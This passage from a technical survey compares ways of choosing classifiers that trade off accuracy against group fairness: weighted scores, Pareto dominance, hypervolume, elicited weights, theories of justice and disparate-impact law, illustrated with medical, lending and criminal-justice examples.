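| Z | 0.70 | 1.00 |

Classifier X is 0.15 more accurate than Y but 0.18 less fair, and Z is 0.22 fairer than Y but 0.10 less accurate, so none of the three is better than another on both measures. If an evaluator ranks them by accuracy + w × fairness, Y beats X only when w is above about 0.83 and beats Z only when w is below about 0.45, so no weight puts Y first. Yet a hospital that needs at least 0.75 on both measures has to choose Y, because X falls short on fairness and Z on accuracy.

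Y lies below the straight line from X to Z, so a weighted sum never selects it, because a weighted sum picks the point furthest out in some direction. Minimizing distance to utopia does select Y, but narrowly, with a distance of 0.297 against 0.300 for Z. A sum of curved utilities of the kind that Kinney's theorem allows can also select Y.

Someone who favours weighted sums can reply that nobody needs Y, because a random mixture of X and Z beats it on both measures. If the hospital used X for a random half of its patients and Z for the other half, its average accuracy would be 0.825, and its fairness would be at least 0.80 when measured by the gap in selection rates or true positive rates. The third section's theorem about choosing at random between policies generalizes this result.

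The reply works where randomising is acceptable, as when a company sends out catalogues. In medicine or criminal justice, two people with identical records could receive different decisions by chance, which many hospitals and courts would refuse to allow. A hospital could instead toss a coin once to choose X or Z for all its patients. This would avoid treating them differently, but the chosen model would fail one of the hospital's two requirements. The mixture's AUC also need not be the average of the two models' AUCs, because AUC compares the scores of pairs of patients, and one patient's score may come from X and the other's from Z.

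Dents in the frontier occur mostly when few models are compared. Menon and Williamson proved that the best attainable frontier has no dents when disparity is measured as a difference in selection rates. But a benchmark ranks only the few models that researchers have submitted, and these can lie anywhere below that frontier.

### Equal weights as a default

Researchers who do not want to take a position often give every objective the same weight. In *MESD*, Popoola and Sheppard (2026) search for models with high AUC, similar selection rates across groups and explanations that are similarly stable across groups. They pick one model from the resulting frontier, by default with a weight of 0.33 on each objective. On German credit data, the model chosen with equal weights was in the middle of the range on both fairness measures. The selection gap was about 0.11 for the model chosen with a weight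 of 0.60 on AUC, and about 0.02 for the one chosen with a setting they call fairness-heavy. Changing the weights therefore affected how evenly the chosen model would lend but barely changed its AUC.

Their rule measures how far each model falls short of the best value on each objective, divides that shortfall by the objective's range on the frontier, and multiplies it by a weight. It then picks the model whose largest weighted shortfall is smallest. Unlike a weighted sum, it can reach points like Y, and with equal weights it would choose Y from the three models above. But dividing by the range makes the trade-off depend on which models are candidates. Suppose AUC runs from 0.76 to 0.77 among the candidates and the selection gap from 0.02 to 0.11. Equal weights then treat one point of AUC as equivalent to nine points of the gap. If someone adds an undominated model that nobody may want, with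 an AUC of 0.68 and a gap of 0.01, the ranges become 9 and 10 points, and the same weights treat one point of AUC as equivalent to about one point of the gap.

Defaults also enter through training. Masroor and colleagues use a training loss with a setting between 0 and 1, where values near 0 favour overall accuracy and values near 1 favour fairness. They set it at 0.5 and call this balanced. *People-Centred Medical Image Analysis via Fairness-Aware Human–AI Cooperation* (Zhang, Masroor and colleagues, 2026) describes the same setting in the same way and applies it to skin lesions, mammograms and two collections of chest X-rays. The scale is measured in units of the loss function, not harm to patients, so 0.5 isn't neutral just because it is the midpoint.

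Nakamoto, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Penalized Fair Regression for Multiple Groups in Chronic Kidney Disease*, leave the weight to the user, which is an improvement, but their scale is also hard to interpret. They predict which patients with chronic kidney disease will develop kidney failure, and they measure unfairness by how far a group's true positive rate falls short of white patients'. Their score penalises

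α × U/U₀ + (1 − α) × (A₀ − A)/(A₀ − 0.5)

where U is the average shortfall, A is accuracy, and the subscript 0 marks the model without a fairness penalty. The implied exchange rate is α/(1 − α) × (A₀ − 0.5)/U₀. The original model had an accuracy of 0.95 and an average shortfall of 0.07, so an α of 0.5 means that one point less unfairness is worth 6.4 points of accuracy. A doctor who chose 0.5 as an even compromise would probably be surprised.

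The same α also produces different trade-offs between accuracy and fairness in different populations. In one simulation, an α of 0.5 lowered accuracy by 3 points and unfairness by 8. In another, where all the groups were small, it lowered both by 7. Someone who accepts the first trade-off might reject the second.

### When a fixed score does no harm

A composite score cannot mislead about a pair of models if one is better on everything that matters. Any score that rises with utility and falls with disparity will rank the dominant model first, whatever its weights. Averaged over 11 combinations of dataset and patient characteristic, the method of Masroor and colleagues, FairDi, had both the highest AUC and the smallest gap:

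| Method | Average AUC | Average gap |
|---|---|---|
| FairDi | 0.914 | 0.017 |
| FIS | 0.898 | 0.025 |
| SWAD | 0.874 | 0.068 |
| GroupDRO | 0.851 | 0.071 |
| Ordinary training | 0.849 | 0.059 |

With the score AUC − w × gap, FairDi comes first and FIS second for every weight w. Only ordinary training changes place relative to the other methods as w changes. Ordinary training overtakes GroupDRO when w is above about 0.2 and SWAD when w is above about 2.7. Between those values the order of all five methods stays the same, and equity-scaled AUC gives the same order. Readers who disagree about the right weight but agree that it lies in this range can all accept the ranking.

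Averages can hide exceptions, such as a small set of eye images on which the gap between men and women was 1.8 points with ordinary training and 3.5 with FairDi. But ordinary training was worse for both sexes. FairDi's AUC was 11 points higher, so a reader would need a w of almost 7 to prefer ordinary training.

The kidney study also includes a ranking that stays the same across a very wide range of weights. Nakamoto and colleagues tried ten values of α, from 0.1 to 0.99, with each of three ways of combining the shortfalls of Black, Asian and Hispanic non-white patients. The 30 resulting scores selected only five different sets of penalties. With one way of combining the groups, all ten values of α selected the same model, even though the implied exchange rate varied almost 900-fold. That model reduced the average shortfall from 7 points to 1 and changed accuracy by less than a point.

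The method of combining the groups mattered more than the value of α. The model that scored highest at every α still had a 10-point shortfall for Asian patients, who made up only 2% of the sample. When the score counted only the worst-off group, an α of 0.4 or more removed that shortfall but lowered accuracy to 90% and the true positive rate from 38% to 31%. An evaluator who varied only α would have missed this trade-off.

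In other studies, a composite score hardly changes the ranking. Zhang and colleagues compare nine methods on ordinary AUC and on equity-scaled AUC, their measure of fairness, as they vary the share of cases that doctors help to decide. On the skin lesions and the mammograms, the two measures rank all nine methods in the same order. On one of the X-ray collections, they differ only in the order of two methods whose equity-scaled AUCs are 0.01 points apart. The new method scores highest on both measures, so the composite does not change the conclusion. But readers learn little about fairness from it, because most of the variation in equity-scaled AUC comes from AUC. In the skin lesion example above, the averaged version gave the fine-tuned model the higher score although its gap between men and women was 26 times as wide.

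Testing a range of weights does not correct for an objective that the score leaves out. One of the older methods in the kidney study had an accuracy of 96% and no measured shortfall for any group. The best new model had an accuracy of 95% and an average shortfall of 1 point, so the older method would have won at every α. But the older method found only 14% of the patients who went on to develop kidney failure, compared with 39% for the new model. Kidney failure was so rare in the data that predicting it for nobody would also have been 96% accurate and perfectly even across groups. Nakamoto and colleagues rejected the older method because doctors need to find these patients early enough to treat them, but their score did not include the share of these patients that each method found.

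## Comparing classifiers without fixing the weights

Evaluators can rule out many classifiers without a composite score, because a dominated classifier loses to the one that dominates it whatever positive weights anyone uses. The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Train or tune each system across its whole range, for example with 25 different penalties for disparity.
2. Measure every objective for each resulting model on data that played no part in training.
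3. Discard the dominated models.
4. Compare the frontiers that remain.

Two invented systems, R and S, with four settings each, show how far this gets:

| Setting | Accuracy | True positive gap | Dominated by |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 0.90 | 0.20 | none |
| R2 | 0.88 | 0.12 | none |
| R3 | 0.84 | 0.10 | S2 |
| R4 | 0.83 | 0.11 | R3, S2 |
| S1 | 0.87 | 0.14 | R2 |
| S2 | 0.86 | 0.08 | none |
| S3 | 0.82 | 0.02 | none |
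| S4 | 0.80 | 0.05 | S3 |

The evaluator can discard half of the models without asking anyone how much accuracy a smaller gap is worth. But the two systems' frontiers cross, so neither system is better throughout. R has the most accurate models, and S has the models with the smallest gaps.

Real frontiers often cross too, but the evaluator can still report the weights at which the best classifier changes. With the score accuracy − w × gap, R1 is best for w below 0.25, R2 from 0.25 to 0.5, S2 from 0.5 to about 0.67, and S3 above that. To choose between the systems, a hospital only has to decide whether its w is above or below 0.5. If it instead sets a maximum gap of 10 points, S2 is the best choice.

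The second and third steps need separate data. Suppose a model finds 80% of the sick patients in both groups, and the test set contains 50 sick patients from each. Chance alone will then produce a measured gap of about 6 points on average. Some settings will look fairer than they are, and these are especially likely to survive when the evaluator discards the dominated ones. Özbulak and colleagues offer the safer option of picking the undominated settings on a validation set and then measuring them again on a test set. They did this for one of their three datasets.

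### Hypervolume and its reference point

Researchers comparing several systems across many settings usually want one number per frontier, and a common choice is hypervolume. The evaluator picks a reference point that is worse than every model on every objective. With two objectives, each model covers the rectangle between itself and that point, and the hypervolume is the total area a system's models cover together. With three objectives, the rectangles become boxes. Dominated models add nothing to the total. If one frontier is at least as good as another everywhere, its hypervolume is at least as large for any reference point.

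When neither frontier is better everywhere, which system ranks higher can depend on the reference point. For example, systems M and N could each have one model, M's with an accuracy of 0.90 and a fairness of 0.70, and N's with an accuracy of 0.80 and a fairness of 0.85.

| Reference point (accuracy, fairness) | M | N |
|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.080 | 0.3 × 0.35 = **0.105** |
| (0.7, 0.5) | 0.2 × 0.2 = **0.040** | 0.1 × 0.35 = 0.035 |

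An evaluator could defend either reference point. A coin toss achieves an accuracy of 0.5. If 70% of cases belong to one class, a model that always predicts that class achieves 0.7, which is the idea behind the Fairea baseline. But the two reference points imply different exchange rates between fairness and accuracy. At M, one point of fairness is worth two points of accuracy under the first reference point and one under the second.

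Moving the reference accuracy from 0.7 to 0.5 adds a strip 0.2 wide to each system's area. The height of the strip is the system's best fairness minus 0.5, so M gains 0.04 and N gains 0.07. If a system has many settings, its fairest model determines the height. An evaluator who chooses a very low reference accuracy therefore gives a system a lot of credit for one very fair model, even if that model is too inaccurate to use. The area under the trade-off curve has the same weakness.

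Du, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Controllable Pareto Trade-off between Fairness and Accuracy*, deliberately moved the reference point. They trained language models to detect hate speech and to recognise medical occupations from biographies. They argue that ordinary hypervolume treats the two objectives equally although the fairness loss is harder to reduce. They therefore chose a point "more favorable to fairness", at (2, 1), where both coordinates are losses and lower is better.

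The numbers in (2, 1) are presumably the limits for the classification loss and the fairness loss, in that order. For a model with losses of 0.5 and 0.2, cutting the fairness loss by 0.01 then adds as much area as cutting the classification loss by 0.019. With limits of (1, 1), the same cut in fairness loss would add only as much area as cutting the classification loss by 0.006. If the order were reversed, (2, 1) would favour accuracy.

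Du and colleagues declare their choice and apply it to every method, which is good practice. Their reason for it is weak, because how hard an objective is to optimise is a poor guide to how much it matters to the people affected. The choice may also have affected the result, since the margins were small and might not hold with a different reference point. On the hate speech data, their method had a hypervolume of 0.73 and the runner-up, EPO, had 0.72. On the occupation data, EPO had 0.53 and two versions of their method had 0.54 and 0.55.

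### Five indicators on a radar chart

Özbulak and colleagues do not rely on hypervolume alone. Their framework, published in December 2025, has five indicators, each on a scale from 0 to 1:

- Hypervolume, measured from the worst possible values, reflects convergence (how close the models come to the ideal) and diversity together.
- Two indicators measure capacity. One is the number of undominated settings, divided by the highest number that any of the compared systems has. The other is the share of a system's own settings that are undominated.
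- Two indicators measure diversity. One is how evenly the undominated settings are spaced, and the other is how much of each objective's range they span.

Each indicator is a spoke on a radar chart. The system's overall score is the area of the resulting pentagon as a share of the largest possible area.

The tests of the framework used three medical imaging datasets. The first has 5,164 retinal photographs for detecting diabetic eye disease, with fairness measured between obese and other patients. The second has 662 chest X-rays for detecting tuberculosis, with fairness measured between men and women. On both, System 1 is a conventional image network and System 2 is a fine-tuned vision transformer. The third has 3,300 maps of the retina for detecting glaucoma, with fairness measured by both sex and race. For this dataset, both systems are hypernetworks, which generate a new network for any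 requested balance. System 1 was trained for fairness between the sexes and System 2 for fairness between racial groups.

| Dataset | System | Hypervolume | Number undominated | Share undominated | Evenness | Spread | Chart area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetic eye disease | 1 | 0.64 | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.49 | 0.40 |
| Diabetic eye disease | 2 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.43 | 1.00 | 0.39 | **0.44** |
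| Tuberculosis | 1 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.15 | 0.68 | 0.22 | **0.29** |
| Tuberculosis | 2 | 0.79 | 0.64 | 0.10 | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.26 |
| Glaucoma | 1 | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.35 | 0.70 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Glaucoma | 2 | 0.73 | 1.00 | 0.46 | 0.77 | 0.15 | **0.35** |

The chart area is itself a composite score. Özbulak and colleagues acknowledge that it treats the indicators as equally important, which may not suit every use. But the weights are not actually equal, because the area is the average product of neighbouring spokes, so how much each indicator counts depends on which two are next to it. If the spokes for tuberculosis ran in the order hypervolume, evenness, share undominated, number undominated and spread, the areas would be about 0.25 for System 1 and 0.26 for System 2, so System 2 would score higher instead of System 1 on the same measurements.

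On glaucoma, System 1 has the larger hypervolume, but System 2 has the larger chart area, mostly because more of its settings are undominated. Özbulak and colleagues describe hypervolume as the more reliable indicator and the capacity indicators as auxiliary, to be used when the others cannot separate two systems. They nevertheless conclude that System 2 is better.

One simulation shows how misleading the chart area can be. It compares a system with a single fixed model to an adjustable system with eight undominated settings. The fixed model has a hypervolume of 0.24, while the adjustable system's settings together have 0.09. If any of those settings were at least as good as the fixed model on both objectives, the adjustable system's hypervolume would be at least 0.24, so none is. Yet the adjustable system has the larger chart area, 0.43 compared with 0.12. The chart area would also penalize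 a system with no conflict between accuracy and fairness, because its frontier would be a single point with zero spread.

A wide spread can also come from useless models. The fairest model in each glaucoma system has no measured gap, an accuracy of 54% and an F1 score (which combines precision with the true positive rate) of 0.70. About 53% of the cases have glaucoma, so a model that gave everybody the diagnosis would score almost the same.

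Evaluators can avoid these problems by publishing the indicators without the area. Even then, a hospital that will install one model gains little from knowing how many alternatives there are or how they are spaced. It needs the accuracy and fairness gaps of each undominated setting, which Özbulak and colleagues also plot.

### Setting the balance after training

Tracing a frontier is expensive if every setting requires a new round of training, and the user is still left with a fixed model when circumstances change. *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off* (Sakata and Fukuchi, 2026) describes a hypothetical company whose large language model meets the fairness guidelines at launch but breaches stricter ones a few months later. Retraining the model just to change its balance between fairness and accuracy could cost too much.

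FairBayes, an older method, allows the balance between fairness and accuracy to change after training, because it applies group-specific cut-offs to a finished model's estimates. A new limit on the gap in selection rates requires only new cut-offs. Methods of this kind can lose a lot of accuracy, though, because the model was trained without regard to fairness.

Sakata and Fukuchi's method, GFB, uses the same cut-offs but takes them into account when training the model. The strictest limit reverses some decisions, and relaxing it restores them, starting with decisions about the people closest to the strictest cut-offs. Those reversals also reduce accuracy the most. GFB therefore trains the model to place more of the affected people close to the strictest cut-offs, so that accuracy recovers quickly as the limit is relaxed. A second term in the training objective keeps the predictions accurate.

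The comparison covers GFB and four other methods on two collections of face images (CelebA and UTKFace), US census income data (Adult) and COMPAS. Like GFB, FairBayes and YOTO can be adjusted after training, and YOTO takes the desired balance between fairness and accuracy as an input. EPO and FairBiNN need a separate model for each balance. The first number in each cell is the ordinary hypervolume, which is measured from the worst corner and is better when larger. The second is an inverted hypervolume, which is measured from the best corner and is better when smaller.

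| Dataset | GFB | FairBayes | YOTO | EPO | FairBiNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 0.82 / 0.23 | 0.73 / 0.26 | 0.61 / 0.32 | 0.77 / 0.46 | 0.69 / 0.38 |
| UTKFace | 0.86 / 0.10 | 0.82 / 0.16 | 0.75 / 0.16 | 0.85 / 0.44 | 0.89 / 0.26 |
| Adult | 0.80 / 0.25 | 0.79 / 0.25 | 0.65 / 0.43 | 0.72 / 0.48 | 0.76 / 0.35 |
| COMPAS | 0.82 / 0.14 | 0.76 / 0.17 | 0.64 / 0.37 | 0.82 / 0.22 | 0.84 / 0.22 |

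GFB generally did at least as well as the other adjustable methods, although it was only slightly better than FairBayes on Adult. Users therefore no longer have to accept a much worse frontier to get an adjustable model. On UTKFace and COMPAS, FairBiNN did better than GFB when the frontiers were measured from the worst corner, but GFB did better when they were measured from the best corner. FairBiNN reached smaller gaps on UTKFace, but GFB was often more accurate where both methods had settings with similar gaps.

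The two corners suit different uses. Ordinary hypervolume ignores a system's bad settings, which makes sense if an expert will test all the settings and install the best. The inverted version counts the bad settings, which matters if a user may change the setting without testing the result. Sakata and Fukuchi report that smaller changes to the reference points left the ranking largely the same.

GFB handles only two groups and two outcomes, and it does not yet cover equalised odds. Applying the right cut-off also requires knowing each person's group, which the law may forbid in lending or hiring.

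### How limited data shift the balance

A hospital that picks a setting from a published curve may not get the balance between fairness and accuracy that it chose. *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney, 2025) studies a developer who chooses a point on the frontier and then estimates the model from limited data. In the paper, one linear model serves two groups, and disparity is the gap between the groups' average squared errors.

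An invented model with one coefficient, b, illustrates the main result. The best value of b is 1 for group 1 and 0 for group 2, so the errors that a better b could avoid are (1 − b)² for group 1 and b² for group 2. A developer who gives the groups equal weight wants b = 0.5, but a limited sample may give a slightly different estimate.

| Estimated b | Error in group 1 | Error in group 2 | Average | Gap |
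|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.2500 | 0.2500 | 0.2500 | 0 |
| 0.55 | 0.2025 | 0.3025 | 0.2525 | 0.10 |
| 0.60 | 0.1600 | 0.3600 | 0.2600 | 0.20 |

With b at 0.55, the average error rises by only 1%, because one group gains almost as much as the other loses, but group 2's error is now 50% higher than group 1's. Monitoring only overall performance would miss this. Fallah and colleagues prove that linear models behave this way in general and find the same mechanism in logistic regression. They also prove a bound on how far the groups' errors can differ from the intended ones, which holds simultaneously for every point on the frontier. The bound is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample sizes, so halving it takes four times as much data.

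More data from the right people would help, but the developer has to weight the groups' errors to decide who those people are. Suppose the developer already knows how characteristics are distributed in two groups, and the groups have the same distribution and equally noisy outcomes. The best sample is then divided in proportion to the weights, so weights of 0.8 and 0.2 mean four times as many cases from group 1 as from group 2. If the weights are equal but one group's outcomes vary twice as much around the prediction, that group needs twice as many cases. A more even split is better if the developer also has to learn the distributions from the sample and the groups need very different models.

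A developer usually collects data before anyone has chosen a balance between fairness and accuracy. The sampling plan makes some points on the fairness-accuracy frontier more reliable than others, so it can build a weighting into the comparison before the evaluator measures anything. Taking equal samples from both groups does not solve this, because both depend on the same model, and the same mistake in it can hurt one group more when its members' characteristics vary more.

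Evaluators also want to know how close each system comes to the best attainable frontier. Sharma, Koç and colleagues (2026), in *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels*, estimate that frontier without training a fair classifier. They need only each case's group and its soft label, the probability that the outcome is positive. For a photograph, this could be the share of people who said it shows a certain object. They use one part of the data to estimate the best cut-offs for a given exchange rate, and another part to estimate the errors and disparity those cut-offs would produce. They trace the frontier by repeating this for other exchange rates.

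On artificial data, images and the census income data, the estimated curve had lower error at the same disparity than three established methods, and it varied least across five runs. A fourth method, MIFPO, often produced a lower curve still for disparity in selection rates. Sharma and colleagues explain that MIFPO calculates a different, more optimistic limit, so comparing systems with it would exaggerate how much they could improve.

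The estimate depends on the accuracy of the soft labels. For the income data, these came from a logistic regression, which can be wrong. If it gives people a 90% chance when the true figure is 70%, the estimated frontier will be based on a 10% error rate for them, when even the best rule would have a 30% error rate. An evaluator would then fault every real system for missing an unattainable target. Small groups can also require much larger samples. In the guarantee for demographic parity, the number of cases needed to locate a group's cut-off can grow with the inverse fourth power of the group's share of the population. For the same exchange rate and precision, a group that makes up 10% of the population could need a sample 625 times as large as one that makes up half. The guarantee is cautious, so fewer cases may be enough in practice.

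### Which objectives to count

A longer list of objectives is fairer to people who care about different things, but it leaves less for dominance to decide. Suppose 25 models have scores that are independent across objectives. On average, this many would be undominated:

| Objectives | Undominated models out of 25 |
|---|---|
| 2 | 3.8 |
| 3 | 8.1 |
| 5 | 16.8 |
| 10 | 24.5 |

With ten independent objectives, the evaluator would usually return the whole list of models. Real objectives are not independent. Several fairness measures often improve together, which leaves fewer undominated models, while conflicting objectives leave more. In the medical imaging results above, the share of undominated settings ranged from 10% to 56% with two objectives and from 35% to 46% with three, so it depends on more than the number of objectives. Özbulak and colleagues warn that the computation needed for their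 indicators grows exponentially with the number of objectives.

Someone still has to choose the list, and the choice can affect which method looks best. Saini, Hernandez and colleagues (2025), in *Evolved Sample Weights for Bias Mitigation*, compared three ways to weight training examples: a genetic algorithm that improves the weights over many generations, a standard formula, and equal weights. They drew frontiers for eleven datasets, with accuracy or AUC on one axis and one of two fairness measures on the other. The genetic algorithm's advantage depended strongly on the fairness measure. It beat the alternatives on the most datasets when fairness meant equal selection rates, whichever performance measure they used.

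Their other fairness measure shows that an axis can have weights inside it. For each group, it multiplies the distance between the group's false negative rate and the overall rate by the share of the population who are positive cases from that group, then reports the largest result across groups. Suppose a hospital misses 30 percentage points more of the sick people in a small group than it does overall, and those sick people make up 1% of all patients. The result for that group is 0.003. A difference of 2 points in a group whose sick members make up 20% of patients gives 0.004, so the measure would rank the second problem as worse, though many doctors would disagree.

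Choosing the axes is therefore a value judgement, as the objection says, but a smaller one than fixing an exchange rate. Dominance does not depend on units, so nobody has to decide how a point of accuracy compares with a point of disparity, or whether reducing a gap from 2 points to zero matters more than reducing it from 20 to 18. People who favour different objectives can agree to list all of them, though fewer models will then be dominated.

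The judgement still matters, especially for levelling down. In the previous section's cancer example, classifier C was identical to A except that it missed 20 more sick people in group 1. A does not dominate C if the objectives are accuracy and the true positive gap, because C has no gap, but it does if the objectives are the missed cancers in each group and the false alarms. In that case the evaluator can discard C. Fallah and colleagues, following Liang and colleagues, include the gap as an objective alongside each group's error, so C would not be discarded under their definition. An evaluator who publishes each group's missed cancers and false alarms lets readers apply whichever definition they accept.

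## Who chooses the balance, and by what procedure

If the right balance between fairness and accuracy depends on the application, somebody has to choose it for each one. A hospital, for example, can compare each group's missed cases and false alarms under every undominated model, but it still has to choose one model to install. Researchers have proposed several procedures for making this choice, and discrimination law rules out some of the results.

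### Inferring weights from comparisons

Few people could say what exchange rate they hold between accuracy and fairness, but most can say which of two classifiers they prefer. Hiranandani, Narasimhan and Koyejo (2020), in *Fair Performance Metric Elicitation*, use answers of this kind to work out the weights. They assume that a person already ranks classifiers by a formula, even if the person could not write it down. For a yes-or-no classifier and two groups, the formula is

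cost = (1 − λ) × (a₁ × FNR + a₂ × FPR) + λ × (b₁ × FNR gap + b₂ × FPR gap)

FNR and FPR are the overall false negative and false positive rates. A lower cost is better. The a weights set the relative importance of the two kinds of mistake, the b weights do the same for the two gaps between groups, and λ, which lies between 0 and 1, sets the balance between performance and fairness.

The gaps are absolute differences, so the formula changes direction whenever the groups swap places. The method asks only questions that avoid this:

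1. Both groups have the same error rates, so the gaps are zero. If a doctor would rather miss 20% of sick patients and have 30% false alarms than the reverse, a₁ is larger than a₂. Further questions narrow down the ratio.
2. One group gets a trivial classifier, such as one that flags everybody, while the other group's rates vary. It is then clear which group has the higher rates. The answers depend on both a and b, and since a is known by now, a second round with a classifier that flags nobody is enough to solve for b.
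3. Only λ remains. The method takes two guesses at λ, finds the best option under each, and asks which option the doctor prefers. It repeats this until the range is small.

A high enough λ can commit a doctor to an option that is worse for one group and better for neither. Suppose that a₁ is 0.8, that the doctor cares only about the gap in missed cases (b₁ = 1), and that each group has the same number of sick patients. The doctor is asked to compare two options with the same false alarms. The first misses 30% of sick patients in both groups, and the second misses 20% in group 1 and 30% in group 2. The first is better under the formula if λ is above 0.29. A doctor who cares a great deal about gaps but would never level down in this way does not fit the formula, yet the method would still return a λ for that doctor. Hiranandani and colleagues acknowledge that their formula may not match how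 people really judge.

The number of questions is also a problem. At their tolerance of 0.001, and assuming each step halves the remaining range, their query counts come to about 550 questions for two classes and two groups, and about 68,000 for five of each. A doctor who took ten seconds per question would need an hour and a half for the smaller case. A tolerance of 0.05 would cut that case to about 260 questions.

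Hiranandani and colleagues tested the method on simulated people, 100 for each combination of two to five classes and two to five groups. It recovered weights close to the true ones and ranked real classifiers almost perfectly, though the error in λ grew with the number of groups. But the simulated people were programmed to follow the formula. *Quadratic Metric Elicitation for Fairness and Beyond* (2020) and *Metric Elicitation; Moving from Theory to Practice* (2022) each describe a trial with ten real people, probably the same trial. The participants compared tables of correct and mistaken predictions in a web tool, and the researchers checked whether the recovered weights predicted their answers to new, randomly chosen comparisons. The participants weighed only the two kinds of mistake against each other, without any groups, so the trial cannot show whether people have a stable λ.

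Hiranandani and colleagues say weights learned on one dataset can be used on another if the expert believes the context and trade-offs are the same. This condition is stricter than it sounds because the weights apply to rates. As the second section's cancer example showed, errors that do the same harm call for a different weight when the disease is rarer. A doctor whose values had not changed could therefore need new weights at another clinic.

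The method also "leaves open the key question" of whom to ask. Hiranandani and colleagues mention an expert, a panel, or a whole population of users, whose preference a company could infer by comparing engagement with two classifiers. Comparing engagement might work for a music app, but it would be a poor guide for a lender because the people it wrongly rejects have no loan to engage with.

### From a theory of justice to a point on the frontier

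Hertweck and colleagues start with an explicit discussion of values. Their loan example shows how to express the answers to their six questions, listed in the second section, as numbers. The bank answers the first question with the profits and losses given in the first section.

Representatives of the applicants, or experts, answer the next four questions. They assign a value to each outcome for an applicant, from +10 for a loan repaid to −5 for a default. They decide to compare women with men, and to count only people who would repay, because in their view defaulters have no equal claim to a loan. They then adopt the maximin pattern, which aims to make the worse-off group as well off as possible. The fairness score is the lower of two average values, one for women who would repay and one for men who would repay. In the first section's opening table, those averages would be 7.8 for group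 1 and 4.5 for group 2, so the score would be 4.5.

Together, these answers have an effect that the representatives might not intend. Once defaulters have no claim, the fairness score no longer includes the −5 for a default, so it leaves out the harm to people who take on debts they can't repay. Giving everybody a loan then earns the maximum score of 10, and only the bank's own losses limit lending.

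The fifth question can change which rules are on the frontier at all. Take four invented lending rules:

| Rule | Bank's profit per applicant | Average utility, women who would repay | Average utility, men who would repay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 4 | 8 |
| 2 | 9 | 6.5 | 9 |
| 3 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| 4 | 2 | 7.5 | 9.5 |

An egalitarian wants equal averages and finds rule 3 the fairest. By that standard, rule 4 is dominated because it has a wider gap and a lower profit. Under maximin, rule 4 is the fairest and none of the four is dominated. A prioritarian adds up everyone's utility, with extra weight for the worse-off. If women's utility counts double whenever they are worse off, rule 4 is again the fairest and rule 2 dominates rule 3. A sufficientarian wants every group above some minimum and, if that minimum is 6, accepts every rule except rule 1. *Distributive Justice as the Foundational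 Premise of Fair ML* (2023) sets out the mathematics of the framework and derives equal opportunity from egalitarianism by counting only qualified people and treating every selection as equally good for them.

The sixth question is where to stop, and Hertweck and colleagues admit that there is no theory for deciding this. On the German credit data, they pick out three profitable rules as good compromises, because the next step towards profit would earn the bank little more but harm the worse-off group a lot.

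The reasoning behind their three picks is better than that admission suggests. In the invented table, under maximin, moving from rule 1 to rule 2 costs the bank 0.4 units of profit for each unit the worse-off group gains. Moving from rule 2 to rule 3 costs it 4 units for each unit gained. Anyone willing to give up between 0.4 and 4 units of profit per unit gained will choose rule 2, so a bank and its applicants can differ up to tenfold on the right rate and still choose the same rule. The lack of a theory for the last step matters a great deal on a smoothly curving frontier, but it may not matter much where the frontier bends as sharply as it does here.

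Hertweck, Baumann and colleagues (2023), in *FairnessLab*, turned the six questions into a free web tool. The user uploads a record of past decisions and answers the questions. The tool measures the fairness and efficiency of those decisions, tries many pairs of cut-offs for the two groups, and plots the pairs for which neither measure can be improved without worsening the other. With COMPAS, it found rules that were both fairer and more efficient than the existing decisions. They warn that this does not make COMPAS fair, and that the utilities would change if a court used the scores to offer places in rehabilitation instead of to detain people. They also suggest that users publish a report of every answer with its justification, which would make it harder for a company to pass an audit by choosing an unsuitable measure. The report would be less useful if the company had tried many sets of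 answers and published only one.

### Seeing the frontier before choosing

Hertweck and colleagues start by asking for values and show the trade-off last. *First-See-Then-Design* proposes instead that the lender, the applicants and a regulator see what is attainable under several theories of justice before they commit to any of them. As reported in the second section, one theory would reduce a lender's utility on the German credit data by about 2% of its maximum, and another by more than 25%. People who had adopted the second theory as a fixed requirement would learn the size of the loss only afterwards.

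The stakeholders also need to see the right frontier. In the same data, the rules on the frontier for accuracy and equal opportunity covered only a small part of the range of profit and applicant welfare, and other rules often achieved more of both. A hospital or bank that publishes the usual accuracy chart may therefore be leaving out its best options without knowing it.

People who look first can also learn whether a lottery would help. The proposal includes rules that give applicants near the cut-off a probability of a loan instead of a definite yes or no. On the German credit test data, with separate rules for each group, allowing this raised the hypervolume (scaled so that 1 is the maximum) from 0.63 to 0.96 when fairness meant equal welfare. When fairness meant the welfare of the worse-off group, the hypervolume went from 0.98 to 0.97. Many people dislike the idea of a lottery for loans,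 and they could see from these figures that there was no reason to consider one under the second theory of fairness.

### What the law fixes

The four-fifths rule, the 80% warning sign in US employment law described in the second section, sets a threshold on the ratio of selection rates but doesn't assign a weight to fairness relative to accuracy. An employer that selects 90% of men and 75% of women passes, with a ratio of 0.83 and a gap of 15 points. One that selects 10% of men and 7% of women fails, with a ratio of 0.70 and a gap of 3 points. An employer already above 80% gains nothing under the rule by narrowing the gap further, and the rule doesn't specify how much accuracy an employer below 80% must give up.

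In the last stage of a disparate-impact case, the plaintiff can propose a less discriminatory alternative. This stage comes closer to a rule for choosing models. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas, 2024) defines such an alternative as a model that one can reasonably expect to be at least as accurate and to have a significantly smaller gap in selection rates. This is close to the definition of dominance. On this reading, the law forbids some dominated models and lets the firm choose among models on the frontier.

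The definition includes "reasonably expect" because measured results are too easy to fake. A plaintiff could submit a rule that selects everyone who was qualified in the firm's old data and everyone in the new data. The rule would be perfectly accurate on the old data and have no gap on the new data, but it would be useless. A court therefore has to judge how a model would do on people nobody has seen, for example by being wary of a complicated model that barely beats a simple one.

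Firms might object that no fairer model of equal accuracy can exist. Laufer and colleagues prove when that is true for somebody who knows every outcome. They measure a firm's utility as the true positive rate minus c times the false positive rate. If group 1 has the higher base rate, a rule with equal selection rates and at least the firm's current utility exists whenever that utility is no higher than

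U* = 1 − min(n₁/n₊, c × n₂/n₋) × (p₁ − p₂)

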